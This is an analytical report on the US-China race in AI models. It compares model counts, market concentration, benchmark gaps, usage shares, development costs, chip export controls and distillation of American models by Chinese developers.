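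China's share falls much further under a stricter rule that counts only frontier models, which Epoch AI selects by their rank in training compute. *70 Years of AI*, an analysis of the same database, attributes two-thirds of these models to the United States, 7% to the United Kingdom and 4% to China. These shares cover many years, including the long period before China had any large models, so they understate China's present position. The analysis is also a less careful source than Stanford or Epoch. Still, a lower share is what one would expect if Chinese developers train many large models but few of the very largest.

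The two rankings measure different things. The large-scale count is a better guide to how many usable models a country's developers can produce, and the notable count is a better guide to whose work other developers have to match. A government choosing a model to run in its own data centre might care more about the large-scale count, though that count would be of little use to a government that wants the most capable system available.

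### The course since 2017

There were few notable models in the early years, and most were American. The current data list 210 for 2017 to 2020, between 37 and 68 a year. *70 Years of AI* dates the emergence of China's laboratories to around 2017 and puts the American share of all models in the database at roughly 60% in 2018. Google accounts for much of the early record. It took part in 193 notable models from 2014 to 2025, almost a quarter of the world total and more than twice as many as Meta, which is second.

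Hardly any of these early models were large by later standards. By the end of 2020 there were three large-scale models in the world, none of them Chinese. China's first appears in Epoch's data around the beginning of June 2021 and is probably Wu Dao 2, which came out at that time. By the end of 2021 there were two or three large-scale Chinese models.

In 2022 Chinese developers added only about two large-scale models, compared with 11 from the United States and 12 multinational ones. The 73% and 15% figures in Draghi's report come from a count that closed in January 2023, around the time the American lead in large models was greatest.

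The number of large-scale models quadrupled from 30 in 2022 to 119 in 2023. China's share of the new models rose from about 7% to 38%, with nearly all of the change coming in the second half of the year. China had six large-scale models in early June 2023 and 49 by the end of December. American developers added about 22 in the same months.

Few people who followed only the AI Index would have noticed the surge in large-scale Chinese models, because its first count for 2023 had four American notable models for each Chinese one. Chinese developers released 45 large-scale models that year but only 15 notable ones, so most of the surge consisted of models that Epoch's curators did not consider notable.

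Excluding multinational models, the two countries released almost the same number of large-scale models in 2024, 58 and 59. China moved ahead in 2025, when it released half of all large-scale models up to early September. China's position among notable models also came to depend on recent releases. Alibaba has released 25 notable models since 2014, 11 of them in 2025.

The share of large-scale models released by countries outside the United States, China and the United Kingdom fell from 19% in 2023 to 13% in 2024 and 7% in 2025 up to September. Late additions will probably raise the last figure, but they would have to more than double it to match the 2023 share.

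The 2026 count is still incomplete in Our World in Data's series on large-scale models, which was updated on 4 September 2026. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up training compute instead of counting models. In data up to 7 August 2026, the United States and China have nearly all the estimated compute of notable models, and other countries' share of compute is even smaller than their small share of the model count.

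### Concentration by country and by company

Economists usually summarise a set of shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). Akimitsu traces it to the economist Albert Hirschman, who introduced the sum of squared shares in 1945, the year in which he also described how large states turn their partners' dependence on trade into political power. The formula is

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

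where each s is one participant's share, written as a fraction. If one country makes everything, the index is 10,000. If four countries make a quarter each, it is 10,000 × 4 × 0.25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same value, which is easier to picture.

The first version of the 2025 notable counts has 89 country credits: 50 for the United States, 30 for China, five for South Korea and one each for four others. The shares are 56%, 34%, 6% and four times 1%. Squaring the exact shares gives

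3,156 + 1,136 + 32 + 5 ≈ 4,330

which is equivalent to 2.3 equal-sized countries. The revised counts have 107 credits and give about 4,170, or 2.4 countries. In both versions the United States and China contribute almost the entire index.

Large-scale models are about equally concentrated. Akimitsu's list of 164 includes 79 Chinese and 68 American models, which gives an index between 4,040 and 4,150, depending on how the other 17 are distributed among countries. China leads this list and the United States leads the other, but the index does not depend on which country holds which share.

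Akimitsu reports a country index of 2,977 for 2023 and 5,539 for 2026, and interprets the rise as a consolidation of capability in the United States and China. The rise up to 2025 looks real, because it is based on more than a hundred models in each year and is consistent with the shrinking share of other countries. It is equivalent to a fall from 3.4 to about 2.4 equal-sized countries.

The index for 2026 is much less reliable because it rests on only 23 models. Its value of 5,539 would fit a split of 16, six and one among three countries, and moving one model from the leading country to the second would lower it to about 5,200. If two countries each had half the models, the index would be exactly 5,000, so a higher value is possible only if one country has more than half. The early data for 2026 therefore suggest that one of the two countries is far ahead of the other, which contradicts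 the near-balance of 2025. A more likely explanation than a real shift is that Epoch had recorded models from the most closely watched companies first.

Concentration is much lower when measured by company than by country. Akimitsu's index for developers is about 490 in 2025, equivalent to some 20 developers of equal size. Notable models are more concentrated, since OpenAI has 20 of the 102 for 2025, Google 14 and Alibaba 11. The 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists give an index of about 880, equivalent to 11 organisations of equal size. That is about a fifth of the country index for the same models.

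A buyer in a third country can thus choose from a fair number of developers, but most are under the jurisdiction of either the United States or China. The company index is more relevant to the risk that a single supplier raises its prices or goes bankrupt, and the country index to the risk that a government restricts what its companies may sell abroad, which could affect many suppliers at once.

A high country index does not prove that anyone has market power. US competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800 (2,500 in their 2010 guidelines), but they apply this threshold to firms that sell competing products. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, and the United States does not set a common price for them. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that even among firms, concentration is not a reliable measure of market power by itself, since it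 can rise because efficient firms win customers.

Like the counts behind them, these indices do not account for how many people use a model or whether its weights are open. They also show little about what happens in smaller countries. South Korea's eight notable models contribute 56 points to the revised index of 4,170. If South Korea had released none, the index would have been several hundred points higher, mainly because the American and Chinese shares would have grown, but that change could greatly understate what the South Korean government would lose by having no capable domestic model.

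## Shares by performance and by use

The ten highest-scoring models in early December 2026 all came from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In January, at least three of the top ten were Chinese. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, takes both rankings from the Intelligence Index, a combined test score from the independent company Artificial Analysis.

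A count of releases misses such a change, but a country's share by performance depends on how many of the top models are included. Five of the top 17 models in December were Chinese, all ranked between 12th and 17th, so China's share was 29% of the top 17 and zero of the top ten. Most comparisons therefore measure how far the best Chinese model is behind the best American one instead of using shares.

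### What a 2.7% lead means

Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026. In *Inside the AI Index*, a summary of the index, Lynch (2026) concluded that China had "nearly erased any U.S. lead".

The website Arena rates AI models by showing people answers from two anonymous models and having them vote for the better one. Anthropic's best model reportedly had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

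The arithmetic is correct, but the percentage means very little. Arena calculates ratings from votes much as chess federations calculate them from games, and only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If the difference is d, the higher-rated model's expected share of the votes is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Arena could subtract 1,000 from every rating without changing any prediction, but the American lead would then be 39 out of 464, or 8.4%. If it added 10,000 instead, the lead would be 0.3%.

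For a 39-point difference, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.0975)) = 0.556, so the American model would win about 56% of comparisons with the Chinese model. Lynch is right that the lead on Arena was small, but the 2.7% figure is a poor way to show it.

Eight months later, the gap was again 39 points. For the week of 16 to 22 November, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with 1,488. Given the published margins of error, the true difference is probably between 28 and 50 points, which means Gemini 4 Carbon would win 54% to 57% of comparisons with Kimi K3.

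This stability may be due more to how Arena works than to the models. Its ratings can only reflect differences that voters notice, and voters may not notice many on everyday questions. In November, Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model and the leader of the Intelligence Index, had 1,503 points, the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Since Arena rates these two models equally, it is unlikely to register much progress on difficult tasks.

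The gaps are larger in Arena's specialised rankings. In front-end web development, Claude Fable 5.2 was 73 points ahead of Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, enough to win about 60% of comparisons. The ranking for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, measures net improvement as a percentage instead of using ratings. Fable 5.2 scored 27.4% in that ranking, while Qwen4 Max, again the best Chinese model, scored 7.3%.

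### The lag in months

The gap between American and Chinese models can also be expressed as the time since an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese one. Epoch AI measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months.

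The US government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI (2026) found it about eight months behind. The method comes from educational testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's probability of solving the task is

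pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Apart from the choice of units, this is the Arena formula with a task in place of the rival model. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds of success.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on that scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance. The American model closest to DeepSeek's in ability was GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

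In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implies a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On abstract puzzles from a mostly secret set, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

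CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in an American lead. But it fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek chose which results to report, so eight months seems the better estimate. That estimate depends on CAISI's decision to give five fields equal weight, and someone who needed a model only for competition mathematics would have found almost no lag.

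The next Chinese model that CAISI assessed had a smaller lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber capabilities, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

Epoch AI also found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average. Most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so this is a reasonable guide to China's position, though the comparison is not quite the same as the one that gave the earlier seven-month lag.

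The gap in ability can grow even as the lag shortens if the frontier is moving faster. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models improved by six points a year. A four-month lag at the faster rate is a gap of 4.7 points, while a seven-month lag at the slower rate is a gap of 3.5 points.

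A gap in points does not convert directly into a lag in months. The four-month lag corresponded to an average gap of eight points, which would take seven months to close at 14 points a year. The two measures differ probably because progress comes in jumps. A single American release can raise the frontier from just below a Chinese model's level to well above it, so a Chinese model released a few months later can be many points behind.

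### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

Opinions about the gap have changed faster than any of these measurements. The biggest shift in opinion followed the release of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 20 January 2025. Lynch notes that R1 briefly matched the top American model that February, but on Epoch's index neither R1 nor any other Chinese model reached the frontier.

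President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call", according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, a summary of a Stanford analysis. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated open models as strategically valuable, and in August OpenAI released its first open-weight models in nearly six years. The Stanford researchers think the Chinese releases probably made Americans more willing to accept the risks of open weights.

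Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited Arena rankings in which K3 beat Claude Fable 5 at front-end coding. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that K3 was within three points of Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, at about a third of the cost per task. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that K3 had overturned the usual estimate that China lagged by six to eight months. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the new gap at a couple of weeks.

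Others thought this was far too short. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six. He suspected that K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical work, and noted that all its scores came from running it at maximum effort. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), an evaluation by the British and American government institutes, found K3 significantly worse than the newest frontier models at finding and exploiting security flaws.

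The longer estimates of the gap look more convincing, since K3's best results were in rankings by user votes and on tests where its rivals already scored close to the maximum. The gap is also usually narrowest just after a major Chinese release, which is when journalists are most likely to write about it, so an average over several months is a better measure than the gap on launch day.

### Scores at the end of 2026

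The gap between the best US and Chinese models on the Intelligence Index was small for most of 2026, starting at four points in January. At the end of April, GPT-5.5 led the best Chinese models by 60 to 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By July, K3 had reduced the gap to three points.

On 27 October Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in its index. The new version has harder tasks, such as coding changes that a project's maintainer would accept and scientific work carried out by agents. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, up from 45%. Moonshot, the best open-weight developer, was three points behind the leader on the old version and 12 behind on the new one, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

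By 8 December the gap had grown to 18 points. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 62. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* gives the best Chinese score as 47, for a model that MiniMax had released a few days earlier. The gap had grown by 15 points since the old version's last reading. Nine of those points came from changing the tests and six from new releases.

The nine points reflect a real difference, at least in part. When most leading models do well on a test, it can no longer show which is best, and a harder test may reveal a difference that already existed. CAISI also found Chinese models weaker on private tests and agent work. This could be because their developers train on material close to the public tests, or because the models are weaker at long tasks, which many of the private tests involve. However, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score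 of any model on one of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on tasks in a computer terminal.

An 18-point gap does not have to last. MiniMax's score rose from 19 to 47 in one model generation, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). MiniMax's head of developer relations expects the next model to narrow the gap with Claude Opus 5.5, but does not promise that it will overtake it.

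No model from outside the United States and China is in the top ten, so the best one scores at most 51, the tenth-place score. Other countries were no closer to the top a year earlier. In the Stanford analysis, only one of the 25 highest-rated open models on Arena, from Mistral in France, was made outside China.

A country that wants to run a Chinese model itself also has to choose a lower-scoring one. Artificial Analysis classes MiniMax-M4 as proprietary for now, and Moonshot had not released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro when the new index came out. The best models with weights available at that time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32. That was 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and four behind Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model.

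### Models that the companies have not released

These scores cover only models that outsiders can test. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees doubt the strongest can be released safely. The scores therefore understate how capable the best American models are.

Release dates can also understate the lag. Suppose an American company finishes a model in June and releases it in October, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one in December. The lag between releases is two months, but the real lag is six. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, so the real lag could be shorter than in this example. For release dates not to understate it, however, Chinese companies would have to hold back models for as long as American companies do, and they have little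 apparent reason to do so while they are trying to catch up.

An unreleased model makes no difference to a hospital or ministry choosing a model today, because they can't buy it. It matters more for future shares, since a company can use its best model for its own research. 虎嗅网 reports that the share of Anthropic's model development tasks led by Claude, under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

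### Four measures of use

Performance does not show which models people use, and the four measures of use seem to contradict one another. The Stanford analysis in The Decoder gives two, both from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The third comes from *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND. Akimitsu gives the fourth, for OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to models from many companies.

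| Measure | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | 15.8% | 17.1% |
| New fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, by origin of the base model | September 2025 | at most 37% | 63% |
| Visits to chatbot websites | August 2025 | about 93% | about 6% |
| Activity on OpenRouter | July 2026 | about 33% | about 66% |

Download counts include only models whose weights are public, so they exclude the most popular American products, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are hosted. They also measure use poorly, because one company may download a file once and serve a million customers with it, while another's software downloads the same file every time it starts.

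The preprint *Economies of Open Intelligence*, summarised in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, found that only 22% of downloads were of models that generate text, as chatbots do. Models that encode text, for example to make it searchable, accounted for 33%.

The same preprint gives China a much larger lead in 2025, with 44.2% of downloads to 27.9% for the United States. This count includes popular models only in their first year, which probably excludes older American models, such as BERT, that developers still use. If so, the 44.2% better reflects what developers are adopting, and the 17.1% better reflects everything they are running. China leads in both counts, whereas the United States had more than 60% of downloads at the end of 2022. More than 22% of downloads now go to groups that compress or repackage other people's models, so a download of a compressed Qwen model may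 not count as Chinese.

The figure for fine-tuned models comes closer to showing what developers build on, because fine-tuning requires someone to choose a base model and train it further. But it counts every fine-tuned model equally, however many people use it, and leaves out models that companies don't release. Chinese models became the base for most fine-tuned models in early 2025, and they probably still are, since the three best open-weight models at the end of April 2026 were all Chinese.

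Visits to chatbot websites reflect use by a different group, mostly ordinary people. Wang and Siler-Evans used estimates from the web analytics company Similarweb for seven American and 13 Chinese services in 135 countries. Total visits rose from 2.4 billion a month in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025. The Chinese share rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek-R1's release, then fell back to about 6% as American services kept growing. Services from all other countries received 0.15% of visits.

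Chinese services' share of visits varied widely between countries. It was above 20% in 11 countries in 2025, and in Yemen it rose from 5% to 35%. The share tended to be higher in poorer countries, but the correlation with income per person was weak (r = −0.25). Price is an unlikely explanation, since about 98% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. Wang and Siler-Evans think that Chinese models were not good enough before R1. If they are right, Kimi K3 may have caused another rise since these figures were collected.

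Website visits exclude phone apps, models that people run on their own machines, and requests that software sends through an API. Excluding local use almost certainly understates the Chinese share, because few leading American models can be run locally. But app downloads show a similar split to website visits. By June 2025, people had installed DeepSeek's app about a tenth as often as the ChatGPT and Gemini apps combined.

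OpenRouter's data include some of the API traffic that website visits don't capture. Chinese models' share of that traffic was about 16% in August 2025 and roughly quadrupled over the next eleven months. But OpenRouter's customers are developers who want to switch easily between models, and they are probably more sensitive to price than most. A company that has settled on Claude or GPT has little need for an intermediary because it can buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

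OpenRouter's shares also measure the amount of text processed, and cheap models attract bulk work. In July 2025, Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones. At those prices, Chinese models processing 66% of the text would account for only 25% to 33% of spending.

The price advantage of Chinese models has since shrunk, so the July 2026 share may already be out of date. In December, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Intelligence Index at an average cost of $1.01 per task. MiniMax-M4 scored 47 at $1.74 per task, and GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 42 at $5.08. Developers who chose Chinese models to save money now have a reason to reconsider, although these costs are for particular effort settings and cheaper Chinese models remain available.

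The four figures are compatible because they mostly cover different users. A student who uses ChatGPT adds to the American share of website visits. An engineer who downloads Qwen, fine-tunes it and publishes the result adds to the Chinese share of both downloads and fine-tuned models. A start-up that uses DeepSeek through OpenRouter adds to the Chinese share on that platform. A bank that sends its documents to Claude under a contract with Anthropic is not counted in any of the four, although this kind of use is a large part of the market. API customers provided about 85% of Anthropic's revenue when Wang and Siler-Evans wrote their study.

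## Why frontier development concentrated in two countries

A company that sells a model through an API pays to train it before the first sale, and the training cost is the same however many customers it gets. This favours large producers, but it doesn't explain why nearly all of them are American or Chinese. That has more to do with who had capital, chips and researchers when models became expensive, and with how Chinese companies coped with less money and fewer chips.

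### The fixed cost of a frontier model

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, divide a developer's costs into a large fixed cost for computing power, data and staff, a smaller cost for each customised version, and a low cost for each answer. Leaving out customised versions, the average cost per user is

AC = F/q + c

where F is the fixed cost, q is the number of users and c is the cost of serving one of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion worth of computing power for research and development in 2024. Spread over 500 million users, that would be $10 each. A rival with the same fixed cost and 10 million users would have to recover $500 from each, on top of the cost of serving them.

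Vipra and Korinek conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one producer can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where training costs less and more engineers know how to do it. The prediction about competition has held up well, but the one about monopoly is only partly right, since three companies shared the top ten places in December 2026. More than one company may remain at the frontier because investors are willing to fund several laboratories through years of heavy spending.

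The assumption that each answer costs little has weakened the most. Reasoning models and agents do far more computation per request than the chatbots of 2023 did, which raises the cost per answer and reduces the advantage of having many users. But the fixed cost has also risen steeply. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data to estimate that the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's.

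Even that estimate understates what a newcomer would have to spend, because it includes only the part of the hardware's value that the training run used up and leaves out earlier research. Of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

A middle-sized state with an AI budget of $1 billion a year could afford one frontier training run, perhaps two, if it already knew exactly what to train. But Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate at which the state's annual budget would last about nine days. Some of that spending presumably goes on serving customers, but even if only a tenth went on development, Anthropic would still spend as much on development each quarter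 as the state spends on AI in a year.

### Capital, cloud companies and data centres

According to the AI Index, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. This overstates the gap because the Chinese figure leaves out state funds and what companies such as Alibaba spend from their own revenue.

Nobody seems to have a good total for the money that the private figures leave out. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* cites an industry association's estimate of well over $150 billion in Chinese government funding for semiconductors from 2014 to 2030, or about $9 billion a year. Adding that to China's private figure would lower the ratio to roughly 13 to 1. The adjustment is crude because the money is for all kinds of chips and some of it is still to come. Counting companies' own spending could move the ratio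 in either direction, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon also pay for data centres out of revenue.

These cloud companies are a large part of why American laboratories could grow so fast. Microsoft reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer to train and run OpenAI's models. A laboratory with such a partner doesn't have to build its own data centres, and the partner gets a product that brings customers to its servers. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek listed five independent AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that large technology companies had invested in all of them. According to Akimitsu, the three largest cloud companies, all American, have 63% of the world market.

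American companies also bought or invested in laboratories elsewhere. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, three years before the transformer was introduced, and Nvidia, Oracle and Salesforce invested in Cohere, a Canadian developer. Promising foreign laboratories had few sources of computing power other than American companies. China had a similar company in Alibaba, which rents out cloud computing and develops its own Qwen models.

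Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Like a count of models, this gives small and large entries equal weight, so computing capacity is a better measure. The world's AI chips had the combined computing power of about 17.1 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022), and the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Chips designed by Nvidia provide more than 60% of that capacity, and those designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, has a small but growing share.

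Electricity supply may limit what further American investment can achieve. A typical new power plant in the United States now waits about five years for a connection to the grid, up from less than two in 2008, according to Akimitsu. Data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

### Where researchers work

Few people have ever trained a frontier model, and most of them work for companies that already make one. New specialists take years to train, so a new laboratory has to hire from these companies, usually at a higher salary. Talent was already concentrated in 2019, when Google contributed more papers than any other organisation to NeurIPS, the most prestigious AI conference, with Stanford University a distant second.

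Having many researchers is not enough for a country to develop frontier models. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, yet Singapore has one notable model for 2025 and Switzerland has none. Their researchers may be as good as California's, but neither country has a company that can spend billions of dollars on a model.

China has plenty of researchers of its own. Tsinghua University in Beijing has contributed to 26 notable models since 2014, as many as Stanford. China also leads the world in AI publications, citations and patent grants, and it accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

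The United States still has more AI specialists than any other country, but Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, including a fall of 80% in the last year alone. Because the 80% is measured from an already reduced number, the last year accounts for about half of the total decline.

A drop that sudden could partly reflect moves that the data don't yet include. If the drop is real, it will weaken American laboratories only gradually, because it affects new arrivals and not the much larger number of people already there. Departures from that larger group would have a greater effect.

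### China's route

Chinese developers reached second place with much less private capital than American developers, helped by their home market. The leading American laboratories do not offer their models in China, so Chinese companies can spread their fixed costs over a very large population with little foreign competition. The government also supports demand by encouraging manufacturers to adopt AI.

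Kyle Chan testified to a US congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories try to get more performance from limited computing power because they have fewer chips and less capital than their American competitors. DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design is an example. But a developer that publishes its methods will find it hard to keep an advantage in efficiency, because American companies can apply the same methods on many more chips.

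Open release also suits a company that is behind. Vipra and Korinek made this argument about Meta, which was not the first to sell a leading chatbot and instead tried to become the main supplier of open models. Giving away a model attracts developers who improve it and build products around it, and the company can earn money from related services such as hosting. The same reasoning largely applies to Alibaba, which sells cloud computing. The incentive weakens as a company catches up, which may be why MiniMax has not released the weights of its top-scoring M4.

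State support also has disadvantages for the laboratories. The Chinese government wants the country's companies to buy domestic chips, and in 2026 it held back imports of American chips that Chinese AI developers wanted.

### US chip export controls

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has used them to limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also apply to many chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips.

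The United States has moved to both tighten and loosen its chip export rules since 2025. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Biden administration issued an "AI Diffusion Rule" in January 2025 that would have required licences for chips worldwide and for some model weights. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, it relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best, and began to consider sales to China case by case.

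In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales then picked up. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts sales of licensed chips of the H200's generation at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But in mid-November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume.

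Kress gave no reason. Beijing's import restrictions are probably part of the reason, since Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would come to $4,000 per chip, because an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sales, or the number is too high. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, which fits the sales figure better.

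Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The US government also suspects Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. Trade data suggest that smugglers have moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

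Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s, far fewer than are used to train frontier models. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

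The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. The United States has therefore tightened its restrictions on the chips China could use to train a frontier model, but has dropped the specific licence requirement for exporting trained models.

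### Whether the controls slowed China

Supporters of the export controls point to the poor quality of Chinese alternatives. David Feith wrote in a paper for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC's manufacturing process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, according to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, and reportedly produces about a third as many working chips from each batch.

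CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029. If so, even the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would add a large amount of computing power, which Beijing gave up by keeping them out.

Critics of chip export controls argue that they have given Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that domestic suppliers would have 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. Spending on chipmaking equipment in China rose more than 53% in early 2025, according to The Cipher Brief. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* compares the chip controls with Cold War limits on exports to the Soviet bloc, which delayed the bloc's technological progress but didn't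 stop it.

The domestic share of China's chip purchases can rise without any growth in domestic production. If China buys 80 American chips and 20 Chinese ones, and export controls then cut American sales to 20, the Chinese share rises from 20% to 50% even if Huawei makes no more chips, and the country ends up with 40 chips instead of 100. The growth in equipment spending is better evidence of a real effort to replace imports. But the Chinese government wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, so the controls can explain only part of that growth.

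Both sides of the debate over chip export controls can be right about different periods. Chinese developers release many large-scale models but few of the very largest, which a chip shortage would affect most. This pattern would be expected if the controls had slowed China at the frontier, but less private capital would also produce it, and nobody can observe how Chinese laboratories would have done with free access to Nvidia's chips. The controls could still backfire later if Huawei and SMIC use their protected market to catch up. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow China, and that smuggling is only one of the reasons.

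### Distillation

Chinese developers can also make up for scarce chips through distillation, which here means training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

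Buying answers to use as training data saves a developer money because it pays for each difficult answer once and can reuse it as often as it likes. It also saves on research, which was the largest part of OpenAI's development spending in 2024. A follower that can buy a few thousand good answers doesn't need to discover how to produce them.

In September 2026, US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Commerce Department officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, warning that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

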